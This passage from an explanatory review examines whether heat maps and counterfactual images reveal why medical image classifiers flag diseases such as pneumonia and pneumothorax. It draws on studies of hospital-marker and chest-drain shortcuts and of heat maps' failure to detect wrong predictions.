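In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) consider more than just complete and linear methods. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down which functions the model could plausibly be. A gradient isn't informative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP isn't informative if the model could be any decision tree. They also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, which amount to knowing something about the model beforehand.

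Knowing how fast the slope can change helps predict the effect of a change in *x*. Suppose the slope at the patient's value is 2. We can't tell from this alone how an increase of 0.1 would affect the score, because the function could turn sharply in between. But if the slope can't change by more than 4 per unit of *x*, the score must rise by at least 0.18. The fluctuating gradients that Smilkov and colleagues found suggest that ordinary image networks don't have a limit tight enough to be useful.

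Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it, which they show can outperform more complex attribution methods. One such test is to cover the marker in the corner of the radiograph. A large fall in the predicted probability would be much better evidence that the model relies on the marker than a red patch there on the heat map. The network still has to be able to handle the edited image normally, which is easier to achieve when covering a marker on a plain black background than a lesion in the middle of a lung.

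## Why a highlighted region is not by itself a reason

Suppose a heat map passed every test in the previous section, so that the red patch over the lower lung of the patient with the cough correctly marked the part of the radiograph that raised the pneumonia score. The clinician would still not know why the program had flagged pneumonia, because the map only shows a location. A reason would have to name something at that location, such as a white area with blurred edges, and connect it to pneumonia in this patient.

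### From a red patch to a diagnosis

A clinician who accepts the flag because the red patch looks right is making an inference, usually without spelling it out:

1. This region of the map is hot.
2. So this region of the image changed the score.
3. So the sign of disease in this region changed the score.
4. So the score rests on good evidence that this patient has the disease.

A heat map shows that a region is hot, but a map scaled to its own maximum has a red area on almost every image.

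A tester has to alter the region and rerun the classifier to show that the region changed the score. Suppose replacing the lower lung with healthy-looking tissue lowers the probability from 0.82 to 0.30, while replacing areas of the same size elsewhere leaves it above 0.78. That is good evidence that the region matters, provided the network handles the edited image like an ordinary radiograph. The heat map alone is weaker evidence, and the impossibility theorem rules out a general guarantee for methods such as Integrated Gradients.

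Replacing the lower lung in the image removes everything there, including the white area, the ribs, the vessels, any wire or tube, and the image's grain. To show that the white area, which is the sign of disease, affected the classifier's output, the tester has to remove it and leave the rest. The tester could also add a similar white area to a healthy patient's radiograph, or look at real patients who have the sign without the things that usually accompany it.

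Even if the classifier does respond to the white area, the flag may be poor evidence of pneumonia, because the meaning of a sign depends on the patients. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used radiographs from several American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of the radiographs had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Suppose a certain kind of white area is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. Finding it multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten:

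- Mount Sinai: 0.342/0.658 × 10 = 5.2, a probability of 84%
- NIH: 0.012/0.988 × 10 = 0.12, a probability of 11%

The heat map could be identical in both hospitals. To find out how good the evidence is, a hospital needs results from its own patients, confirmed by a more reliable test than the radiograph, such as a CT scan.

### Three meanings of "because"

"The program flagged pneumonia because of this area" can be a causal claim about the finished program (the pixels in the area caused the score), about its training (the training data caused the program to use what the area contains), or about the patient's lung (pneumonia caused the area to look as it does).

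Editing the image tests whether the pixels caused the score. Testing the effect of the training data requires changing the data and retraining the model, as Zech and colleagues did. They assembled several sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. In one set, the rate was 5% at both hospitals, and in another it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH.

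The network trained on the balanced set had an AUROC of 0.739 on new patients from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. The network trained on the unbalanced set reached 0.899 on new patients from the two hospitals but only 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 radiographs there showed pneumonia. But the two networks had the same design and training procedure, so the difference in pneumonia rates must have led the second network to rely on signs of which hospital an image came from. A heat map couldn't have shown this cause, because it describes a single trained network.

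Whether pneumonia caused the white area is a medical question. A CT scan, a sputum culture, or watching whether the area clears with antibiotics can help answer it. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations of medical AI but accept that these describe a model's behaviour, which has a causal interpretation only if the model itself is causal. An ordinary image classifier isn't causal, because it learns whatever accompanies the label.

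An image feature that accompanies a label can be an effect of the disease and still be of little use for diagnosis. For example, a chest drain may raise the pneumothorax score. But the drain was placed to treat the pneumothorax, so by the time it appears on a radiograph, someone has already made the diagnosis.

### One place, two features

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set by whether the patient had a drain, and 80% did. The network's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Its positive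 predictions were correct 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

The overall figure does not show that the result is weaker for the patients who most need a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign. They call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning that one label covers distinct, unrecorded groups of patients.

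A heat map may not reveal this problem, because the drain often lies close to the trapped air. Consider three simplified programs that calculate the class score for pneumothorax from two features, each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent:

s = −2 + (weight for air × air) + (weight for drain × drain)

| Program | Weight for air | Weight for drain | Probability with air and drain | Probability with air only | Probability with drain only |
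|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For a patient with air and a drain in the same area, all three programs give a probability of 0.88. Covering the area lowers the class score from 2 to −2 in each case, so the occlusion maps are also the same. But program B would miss an untreated patient with air and no drain, and would flag a patient whose lung has already re-expanded around the drain.

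Grad-CAM's cells are often about 4 cm wide. A finer map would help tell the drain from the air where they are far enough apart, but not where they overlap. Even *MedicalPatchNet*, whose map shows exactly how much each patch of the radiograph added to the score, doesn't show which feature within the patch was responsible.

The AUROCs don't prove that the network used the drains. Doctors may be more likely to drain a large pneumothorax, which would be easier to detect even without using the drain as a clue. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) provides further evidence that classifiers use drains. Pneumothorax classifiers trained and tested on CheXpert performed significantly differently on men and women (p < 0.001), but not when the data were balanced for drains (p > 0.1). The paper concludes that the drain shortcut caused a large part of this gap. A more direct test would be to edit the drain out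 of each image, leave the air in place, and compare the scores before and after.

### Ersatz understanding and the case for explanations

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that explanations of opaque models can give users who accept them "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. In their account, the opaque model makes the prediction, and a second algorithm then finds a simpler function that gives similar outputs. Because this function only approximates the model, the reasons it yields are not necessarily the reasons for the prediction.

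They add that a tiny change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that an approximate explanation can obscure the cause of a mistake instead of revealing it. Users may also combine an explanation with what they already believe to form a convincing but false story.

The argument about approximation applies well to LIME but less well to class activation maps, which rearrange the classifier's score exactly. Even with an exact map, a clinician has to guess which feature in the red area mattered, and a wrong guess leads to a false understanding of the classifier's decision.

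Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a related argument in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021. As Cinà and colleagues summarise it, explanations can be useful for examining a model's general behaviour but not for judging a single prediction. Users often can't tell whether an individual explanation makes sense, so they rely on unjustified intuition. When a radiologist sees red over a white area in the image of the patient with the cough, she will naturally assume that the program recognised the area as she did. She might notice if the program had relied on the shoulder, but not if it had relied on the wrong feature within the lung.

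Cinà and colleagues reply to this and six other criticisms. They argue that every technology can fail, and that users who know how it fails can still benefit from it. Many researchers misuse p-values, for example, but that isn't a good reason to abandon significance tests. This is a fair answer to errors that training can prevent, but training can't help a radiologist tell whether a program used the drain or the air if the overlay contains no information that distinguishes them.

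Cinà and colleagues also think the criticism of individual explanations applies mainly to images, because a single pixel has no clear meaning, whereas each input in a health record does. A doctor who learns that a prediction depended on body mass index and glucose can judge whether that is sensible. But they agree that when a map highlights part of an image, we don't know whether the AI recognised the same thing there as we do. Their defence of individual explanations is therefore much stronger for tables of patient data than for heat maps.

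They also argue that clinicians already weigh conflicting information, such as a CT scan that suggests an infection and blood tests that don't, and could treat an explanation as one more item. But unlike a blood test, a class activation map is not a separate measurement.

The two sides disagree less about developers' use of explanations. Babic and colleagues allow that researchers can use explanations to generate hypotheses and then test them. Cinà and colleagues note that clinical trials are slow and expensive, and suggest that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before a trial begins. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether products should be required to include explanations. Babic and colleagues want regulators to concentrate on safety and effectiveness, with more clinical trials for riskier devices. They also suggest letting users vary the input and see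 how the output changes, which would test a causal claim directly. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, prefers models designed to be interpretable from the start.

### Shortcuts that heat maps helped to find

Heat maps have helped researchers find several shortcuts. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital system a radiograph came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. They then drew class activation maps and found that the network responded strongly to the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

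Zech and colleagues' maps show that the hospital can be identified from the token, but they come from a different network from the pneumonia classifier, so they don't show that the classifier used it. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, DeGrave (2024) describes earlier research as showing that a pneumonia model inferred the hospital from such markers, which is a stronger claim than these maps support.

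The pneumonia classifier's performance is evidence that it used the hospital to make its predictions. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at the NIH, a program that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined data. The classifier, which was trained on both hospitals, reached 0.931 on the combined data, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It did better on the combined data because it could also rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. In Indiana, where this didn't help, its AUROC was 0.815.

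Zech and colleagues found another shortcut at Mount Sinai without using a heat map. A network could tell portable radiographs taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Looking through the images, they found that the two departments used equipment from different manufacturers, and that the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so a classifier could have improved its predictions by recognising the department.

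In a 2021 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee studied programs that detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. The programs' accuracy fell by half on images from an outside source, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked. The researchers looked for the cause only after finding this drop. Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable for clinical use* reports that some of their heat maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The researchers also edited images by hand and used generative programs to transform them.

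In both studies, the maps were one part of an investigation that also compared hospitals. Someone who saw only a few maps that highlighted the lungs could have concluded that the COVID-19 programs were sound. DeGrave notes that the groups that developed such programs had published only one to three heat maps each, and he thinks so few were unlikely to reveal errors.

### When nobody knows what to look for

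In these examples, the researchers already suspected a problem before they drew the maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens without a prior suspicion. They planted shortcuts in the training images for three tasks: estimating bone age from hand radiographs, grading knee radiographs, and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one class. On the hand radiographs, for example, they added the tag to the images of children before puberty.

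They counted a network as flawed if adding the shortcut to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%. They therefore knew whether each network relied on the shortcut before they looked at its maps.

They compared the maps by structural similarity, and consider 0.2 to 0.4 weak and 0.5 to 0.7 moderate. These are the results for the hospital tag on hand radiographs:

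| Comparison | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network's map of a tagged image, compared with a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map of a tagged image, compared with a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed and sound networks' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

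The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but also, to a lesser degree, when the network didn't. The difference was only 0.09 for gradients and at most 0.21 for any method. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that a sound network was relying on it. When the shortcut was a blurred background, none of the methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

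Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the last row that the maps wouldn't alert a developer who only had untagged images. The figures are less clear, because with three of the four methods the flawed network's maps were only weakly similar to the sound network's. But a developer who has just one network has nothing to compare its maps with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. Two sound networks can also produce quite different maps, as Arun and colleagues found on chest radiographs.

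They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. When it did, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people had been warned. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but left them undecided about a classifier they should have rejected. The only group with a median below 3 had been warned and could see how strongly the classifier responded to named concepts, such as stripes. The participants weren't recruited as clinicians, so a later section covers how clinicians respond to a biased model.

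*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut. This can show that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut, but a developer with only one model would have to recognise the trace without that comparison.

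Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attribution methods to confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a specific shortcut. The developer should choose images that contain the suspected shortcut and compute the maps for the class associated with it. Because the maps can give false alarms, the developer should then remove the shortcut from the images and check whether the model's output changes.

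### Shortcuts with no place of their own

Unlike a hospital tag, which sits in one place, some shortcuts are spread over the whole image, such as its brightness, its grain or the traces left by compression software. Zech and colleagues divided each radiograph from the NIH hospital into 49 cells and found that, on average, 35.7 of them were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

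A class activation map can make such a shortcut nearly invisible. Its cells average to the class score minus the bias. Take a map with 100 cells. Suppose the hospital's image processing adds 0.5 to every cell, and a white area in the lung adds 10 to one cell. Their contributions to the class score are then:

- Image processing: 100 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.5
- White area: 10 / 100 = 0.1

In total, the image processing contributes five times as much as the white area. But the cell with the white area has a value of 10.5, while the others each have 0.5, about 5% of the maximum, so the overlay shows one red spot in the lung on a blue background. A cut-off at 15% of the maximum removes the other cells from the overlay. Zech and colleagues also had difficulty with contributions spread over many cells. They had to subtract each map's average to make the metal token stand out, because so many other cells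 also pointed to the correct hospital.

Occlusion can miss a diffuse shortcut for the same reason that it can miss pneumonia in both lungs. To detect the shortcut, the tester would have to alter the whole image at once, for example by giving it the brightness and grain of another hospital's radiographs.

Heat maps also have trouble showing when a missing feature affected the score. A classifier that relies on chest drains to detect pneumothorax may give an untreated case a low score because there is no drain. The map cannot highlight the absent drain, and its blue area looks the same as the blue area on a healthy patient's map.

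Sometimes people can't identify the feature. DeGrave describes programs that predict a patient's race from radiological images, which no physician is known to be able to do. Researchers looked for an explanation in other differences between the patients but found no clear one. This shows that an image can contain information that nobody would recognise in a highlighted area, though not that a diagnostic program uses the same information.

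Comparing results between groups of patients can reveal that a classifier relies on a shortcut without showing where the shortcut is in the image. The groups are easy to form when the hospital has recorded the relevant difference, such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures caused by properties of the image signal that don't appear in clinical records. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also formed groups without such records, using an algorithm to cluster the pneumothorax cases by their values in a late layer of the network. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the cases had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few. A radiologist could have noticed the difference in drains by comparing the two clusters. The same procedure didn't separate the groups well on the bone radiographs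 in MURA, so it can't replace looking through the errors.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's image, edited just enough to change the classifier's output. If the pneumonia probability falls from 0.82 to 0.20 when the white area fades, this suggests that the white area mattered. If the probability falls when the marker in the corner disappears and the lung stays the same, the marker is the likely cause. Unlike a heat map, the original and edited images together can also show a change in brightness or texture across the whole image.

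The simplest way to make one is to edit the image by hand. This works well for testing a particular suspicion, but the editor has to decide what to change. A program can instead search for an image x′ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

[f(x′) − target]² + λ × distance(x, x′)

Here f is the classifier's output, x is the patient's image, and the target is the desired output, such as 0.20. The first part of the sum rewards reaching the target, the second penalises changes to the image, and λ sets the balance between them.

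Searching for any change to an image that alters the classifier's output usually gives a useless answer, because the change can be invisible. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network classified it as an airliner, although a person would still see the dog and the cat. The search has to be restricted to changes that a person can see and that leave the image realistic.

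Image generators are meant to provide this restriction. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. DeGrave describes a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains such a generator to produce images that change the output of the classifier being examined.

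In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied programs that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. They used a generative model to produce counterfactual versions of skin images, and dermatologists then interpreted the differences in medical terms. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*.

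Subtracting one image from the other only gives another map of pixels, but a dermatologist can recognise that the pigment has become more even or the border less irregular. Looking at many pairs also helps to separate a consistent pattern from a peculiarity of one image. DeGrave criticises the usual explanation methods for covering one image at a time and revealing little about how a program behaves across a dataset. His thesis, which includes both this audit and the COVID-19 study, reports severe flaws in the medical AI systems examined.

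Stanford HAI, an institute at the university where some of the researchers worked, says the approach can readily be applied to radiology and pathology. The general procedure does transfer, but each new kind of image needs a generator that can change one feature realistically. That may be harder for chest radiographs, where the ribs, heart, vessels and any tubes overlap.

Researchers can sometimes change the patient instead of the image. DeGrave describes an experiment on an approved European skin cancer program, in which researchers compared its output before and after marking the skin with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use. They found that the program relied partly on the markings. Both images were real photographs, so an image generator could not have introduced the difference. Adding or removing a chest drain for such a test would rarely be acceptable.

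### How the generator can mislead

A generator learns from existing images, so it can learn the same shortcuts as the classifier. If most pneumonia patients in its training data came from a hospital with a marker in the corner, removing the pneumonia may also remove the marker. Suppose it does this to the radiograph of the patient with the cough, and a tester then makes each change separately:

| Image | Probability of pneumonia |
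|---|---|
| Original | 0.82 |
| White area and marker both removed | 0.15 |
| Only the white area removed | 0.78 |
| Only the marker removed | 0.19 |

Someone comparing the original with the generator's image would probably notice the missing white area first and conclude that the classifier had recognised pneumonia. The separate edits show that the classifier relied almost entirely on the marker. A counterfactual image is therefore more useful for suggesting what a classifier might rely on than for confirming it, unless someone has checked that only one thing changed.

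Some generators do not use the classifier at all. DeGrave gives the example of CycleGANs, which learn to transform images from one group to resemble images from another. A CycleGAN could turn radiographs with pneumonia into radiographs without it, and the result would show how the two groups tend to differ. The classifier might use only a few of those differences, or none that a person would notice. Running the classifier on the new image shows whether its output changed, but not which differences caused the change.

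Even a generator trained against the classifier could reach the target output partly through a pattern too faint to see, while the visible change contributes little. A tester can check for this by copying only the visible change onto the original image by hand. If the classifier's output stays the same as for the original, something else in the generated image must have produced the target output.

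Generators also make ordinary mistakes. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, a review, warns that even infrequent errors, such as a missing tumour or a false lesion, can have serious consequences. If a generator mistakenly adds a lesion to a counterfactual image, an auditor could take it for a feature the classifier relies on. A generator trained on few images of chest drains might fail to remove one cleanly, and the auditor could then wrongly conclude that the drain didn't affect the classifier's output.

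There is usually also more than one way to change an output. In program C above, removing either the air or the drain lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.50. If the air is easier for the generator to remove, the counterfactual image will show that the program responds to the disease, but the auditor won't learn that it also responds to the drain without requesting another image that keeps the air.

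## Whether heat maps reveal wrong predictions

A clinician looking at a flag doesn't have the correct diagnosis to compare it with. A heat map is useful as a warning only if it adds information beyond the probability, which the program calculates anyway. If wrong flags had odd maps but also low probabilities, the clinician could use the probability alone.

Researchers often assume that heat maps warn users of wrong predictions. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, for example, states that its heat maps let participants determine whether the AI's output relates to the appropriate area of the image. The evidence for such claims often comes from maps that researchers inspected after they knew which predictions were wrong. *Ulcerative Colitis, LAIR1 and TOX2 Expression, and Colorectal Cancer Deep Learning Image Classification* attributes most of its network's errors to nondiagnostic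 images or to the network focusing on an incorrect region.

To use an odd map as a warning, a clinician would also need to know how often correct predictions have odd maps. Suppose 5% of a program's predictions are wrong, and 30% of the wrong predictions and 10% of the right ones have odd maps. Out of 1,000 predictions, 15 wrong ones and 95 right ones would have odd maps, so most of the warnings would be false.

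### Confidence as the baseline

The simplest sign that a flag might be wrong is a score only just above the threshold. Chapagai and colleagues, whose networks and maps appeared in earlier sections, measure this with the decision margin:

margin = class score − class score at the threshold

A threshold of 0.50 corresponds to a class score of 0, so the patient with the cough has a margin of 1.5, while a patient with a probability of 0.55 has a margin of only 0.2.

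Researchers have found it hard to improve on this kind of measure. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared many ways of detecting a classifier's errors and found that a simple confidence score taken from the classifier's output probabilities worked best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports a similar result for medical images, where none of the more advanced scores consistently beat the simple one across datasets.

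An AUROC can also measure how well a score, such as the margin or some property of the heat map, detects errors. It is then the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

### Three hospital sites and three hypotheses

Chapagai and colleagues trained their convolutional network and vision transformer on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 collection. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH radiographs, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of a radiograph with a finding counted as one decision. The NIH and Hanoi radiographs had labels for twelve findings and the Stanford radiographs had labels for eight of those, which gave 303,768 decisions per network.

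Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and the site. The networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new hospitals, but the thresholds chosen at the NIH didn't always work there. At Stanford, the convolutional network's sensitivity for oedema fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, although its AUROC was 0.83. Each hospital therefore had a different mix of errors, and a warning about individual wrong predictions would have been valuable.

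Chapagai and colleagues specified three hypotheses before the analysis. They expected maps of the same finding to concentrate less on the chest at a new hospital, and wrong flags to have less concentrated maps than correct ones. They also expected concentration and confidence together to detect errors at new hospitals better than confidence alone.

### Anatomical enrichment

A hit rate can't serve as a warning, because it requires an expert's outline of the disease, and when a flag is false there is no such disease to outline. Chapagai and colleagues instead used a score that software could calculate for any flag. The score, which they call anatomical enrichment, is the share of the heat map inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. They also used it to compare Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

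A separate program outlines the lungs and heart, and the chest region is a slightly enlarged envelope around them. If 93% of the attribution lies inside a chest region covering 60% of the image, the enrichment is 0.93/0.60 = 1.55. A map that spreads attribution evenly across the image scores 1, and one that highlights only a marker in the corner scores 0.

Dividing by the size of the chest region accounts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest, but it also means that some of the variation in enrichment comes from the framing of the radiograph. A map that lies entirely inside the chest scores 1.67 if the chest covers 60% of the image and 1.33 if it covers 75%.

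Enrichment is also a very coarse check, because it ignores where in the chest the heat lies. Heat can fall inside the right organ but miss the disease. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports that convolutional networks placed at least 92% of their Grad-CAM maps' total value inside the brain, but the best hit rate for the tumour itself, over all networks and methods, was 25.5%. Enrichment can catch only gross failures, such as a map that highlights a shoulder or a line of text. These are also the failures that people usually have in mind when they propose heat maps as a safeguard.

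### Wrong flags with well-placed maps

Grad-CAM located disease about as well as in earlier studies. On 520 findings at Stanford that radiologists had also marked, its hit rate was 0.575 for the convolutional network and 0.381 for the transformer, compared with 0.888 for the radiologists.

For the convolutional network, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site, for both correct and wrong flags. Fewer than 3% of its flags had an enrichment below 1, meaning that the map was less concentrated on the chest than an even spread would be. Even if all of those flags had been wrong, a clinician who rejected them would have caught at most about 6% of the network's wrong flags. The transformer's Grad-CAM maps were close to an even spread, and 21% to 51% of them had an enrichment below 1, so a value that low was too common to serve as a warning.

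The table gives the AUROC for telling correct flags from wrong ones, using either the margin alone or the Grad-CAM enrichment alone. The last column gives the change when Chapagai and colleagues added enrichment to a combined confidence score.

| Network and site | Share of flags that were wrong | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
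| Convolutional, Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Convolutional, Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 65% | 0.660 | 0.524 | +0.000 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 49% | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 63% | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The margin was a modest signal of wrong predictions, but it beat enrichment in every row. Enrichment was close to chance except for the convolutional network in Hanoi. LIME and SHAP gave similar results. For the convolutional network, both were at or below chance at the NIH (0.496 and 0.454) and somewhat better in Hanoi (0.600 and 0.556). For the transformer, both were between 0.470 and 0.544 everywhere.

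Chapagai and colleagues attribute the weak result to the way confident false positives arise. A network flags pneumonia when it finds strong evidence for it, and most things that resemble pneumonia, such as a patch of fluid or a few overlapping vessels, are also in the chest. A confident false positive therefore produces a hot area in the chest, just as a correct detection does.

Noisy labels may also hide some of the difference in the NIH data. Those labels come from written reports, so some of the flags counted as wrong probably mark real findings that are missing from the labels. Label noise can't explain the Stanford result, where radiologists agreed on the labels and enrichment was still no better than chance.

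*Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way a wrong prediction can have a well-placed map. It covers 1,528 Integrated Gradients maps from three networks, all on VinDr-CXR. When a network predicted the wrong finding, its map still concentrated on real abnormal regions more than chance would predict. For instance, if the patient with the cough had fluid from heart failure in the lower lung, a program could wrongly flag pneumonia but correctly highlight the fluid. Checking the highlighted location can't reveal this error, because only the name of the disease is wrong.

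Zain and colleagues conclude that overlap between a heat map and the boxes experts drew shouldn't count as evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their overlap figures were low even for correct predictions, and their selection rule excluded pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis. The conclusion fits the results from the three sites, but without those results it would rest on one dataset.

### Adding the map to the confidence score

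A weak signal can still be useful if it contains information that confidence lacks. For flags, enrichment was nearly independent of the margin, with rank correlations between -0.15 and 0.15, so enrichment could in principle have helped.

To test this, Chapagai and colleagues combined the margin with a second sign of confidence, the difference in probability between a radiograph and its mirror image. They fitted the weights on half of the NIH test patients, once with enrichment added and once without, then applied both versions to the other half and to the two new sites. The 95% intervals for the gain in AUROC from adding enrichment had upper limits of 0.011 or less for both networks at every site.

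For the convolutional network in Hanoi, adding enrichment lowered the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. At the NIH, flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong than other flags of similar confidence, so the fitted formula treated concentration as a sign of error. But in Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more likely to be correct. Refitting the weights on Hanoi cases corrected the formula's error, but the AUROC gain was only 0.009 (interval −0.008 to 0.024).

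The likely reason for the reversal is the mix of findings at each hospital. Consider a simplified program that flags only enlarged hearts, which always get an enrichment of 1.9, and hazy infiltrates, which always get 1.4. Within each finding, the map says nothing about whether a flag is correct. Each hospital has 100 flags of each kind:

| | Correct enlarged-heart flags | Correct infiltrate flags | AUROC of enrichment |
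|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Hospital B | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.20 |

Enrichment appears to detect errors very well at hospital A and to be badly misleading at hospital B, although at both it only indicates which finding the program flagged. The real data show signs of the same effect. When Chapagai and colleagues analyzed each finding separately, the convolutional network's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so most of the difference between the hospitals disappeared. Differences in labels and in how the hospitals took the radiographs may also have contributed to the original gap.

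A hospital could use either measure to decide which flags to show. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's 1,160 flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it only to 50.3%. In numbers of flags, this means:

| Flags kept | Wrong flags kept | Correct flags lost |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,160 | 656 | 0 |
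| 580 with the largest margins | 244 | 168 |
| 580 with the highest enrichment | 292 | 216 |

Choosing flags by margin is better on both counts, but it still discards a third of the correct ones. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag: 64.8% of the chosen flags were wrong, compared with 63.6% of all flags.

### Missed findings and changes over time

Enrichment did help distinguish findings the convolutional network had missed from those it had correctly ruled out. In Hanoi, a missed finding had a more concentrated map than a correct negative 78% of the time. Most missed findings were near misses, with strong evidence that fell short of the threshold. The margin already captures this, with an AUROC of 0.842 in Hanoi.

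After Chapagai and colleagues refitted the weights on local cases, enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and by 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. This is the best result for heat maps in the study, but it comes from an exploratory analysis and requires labelled cases from each hospital. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital would do better to use those cases to reset its thresholds and confidence scores. Software that displays maps only for flagged findings also wouldn't show clinicians the maps for missed findings.

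Heat maps might instead reveal that a whole hospital differs from the one where a program was trained. For the convolutional network, the maps of five out of six findings were less concentrated on the chest at Stanford than at the NIH. For enlarged hearts, the median enrichment fell from 1.94 to 1.71. In Hanoi, the maps of four out of ten findings were also less concentrated. The transformer's maps became more concentrated for some findings and less for others, so a change in the maps didn't show whether the predictions had become less reliable.

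According to Chapagai and colleagues, Mamun and colleagues (2026) found that the attribution inside the lungs stayed largely stable when they tested classifiers on a new dataset, but calibration got worse. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, for example whether 80% of patients given a probability of 0.80 have the disease. A hospital monitoring only the maps would have had little reason to suspect that the probabilities had become less accurate.

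### The colonoscopy study

In one study, better-placed maps did accompany more accurate predictions. Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, tested four algorithms on 2,133 images of 376 colorectal polyps from two Dutch hospitals. The algorithms classified each polyp as benign or premalignant, and laboratory examination of the tissue gave the correct answer. A research physician outlined the polyps so that the researchers could calculate how much of each Grad-CAM hot area lay on the polyp:

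coverage = (hot area on the polyp) / (total hot area) × 100%

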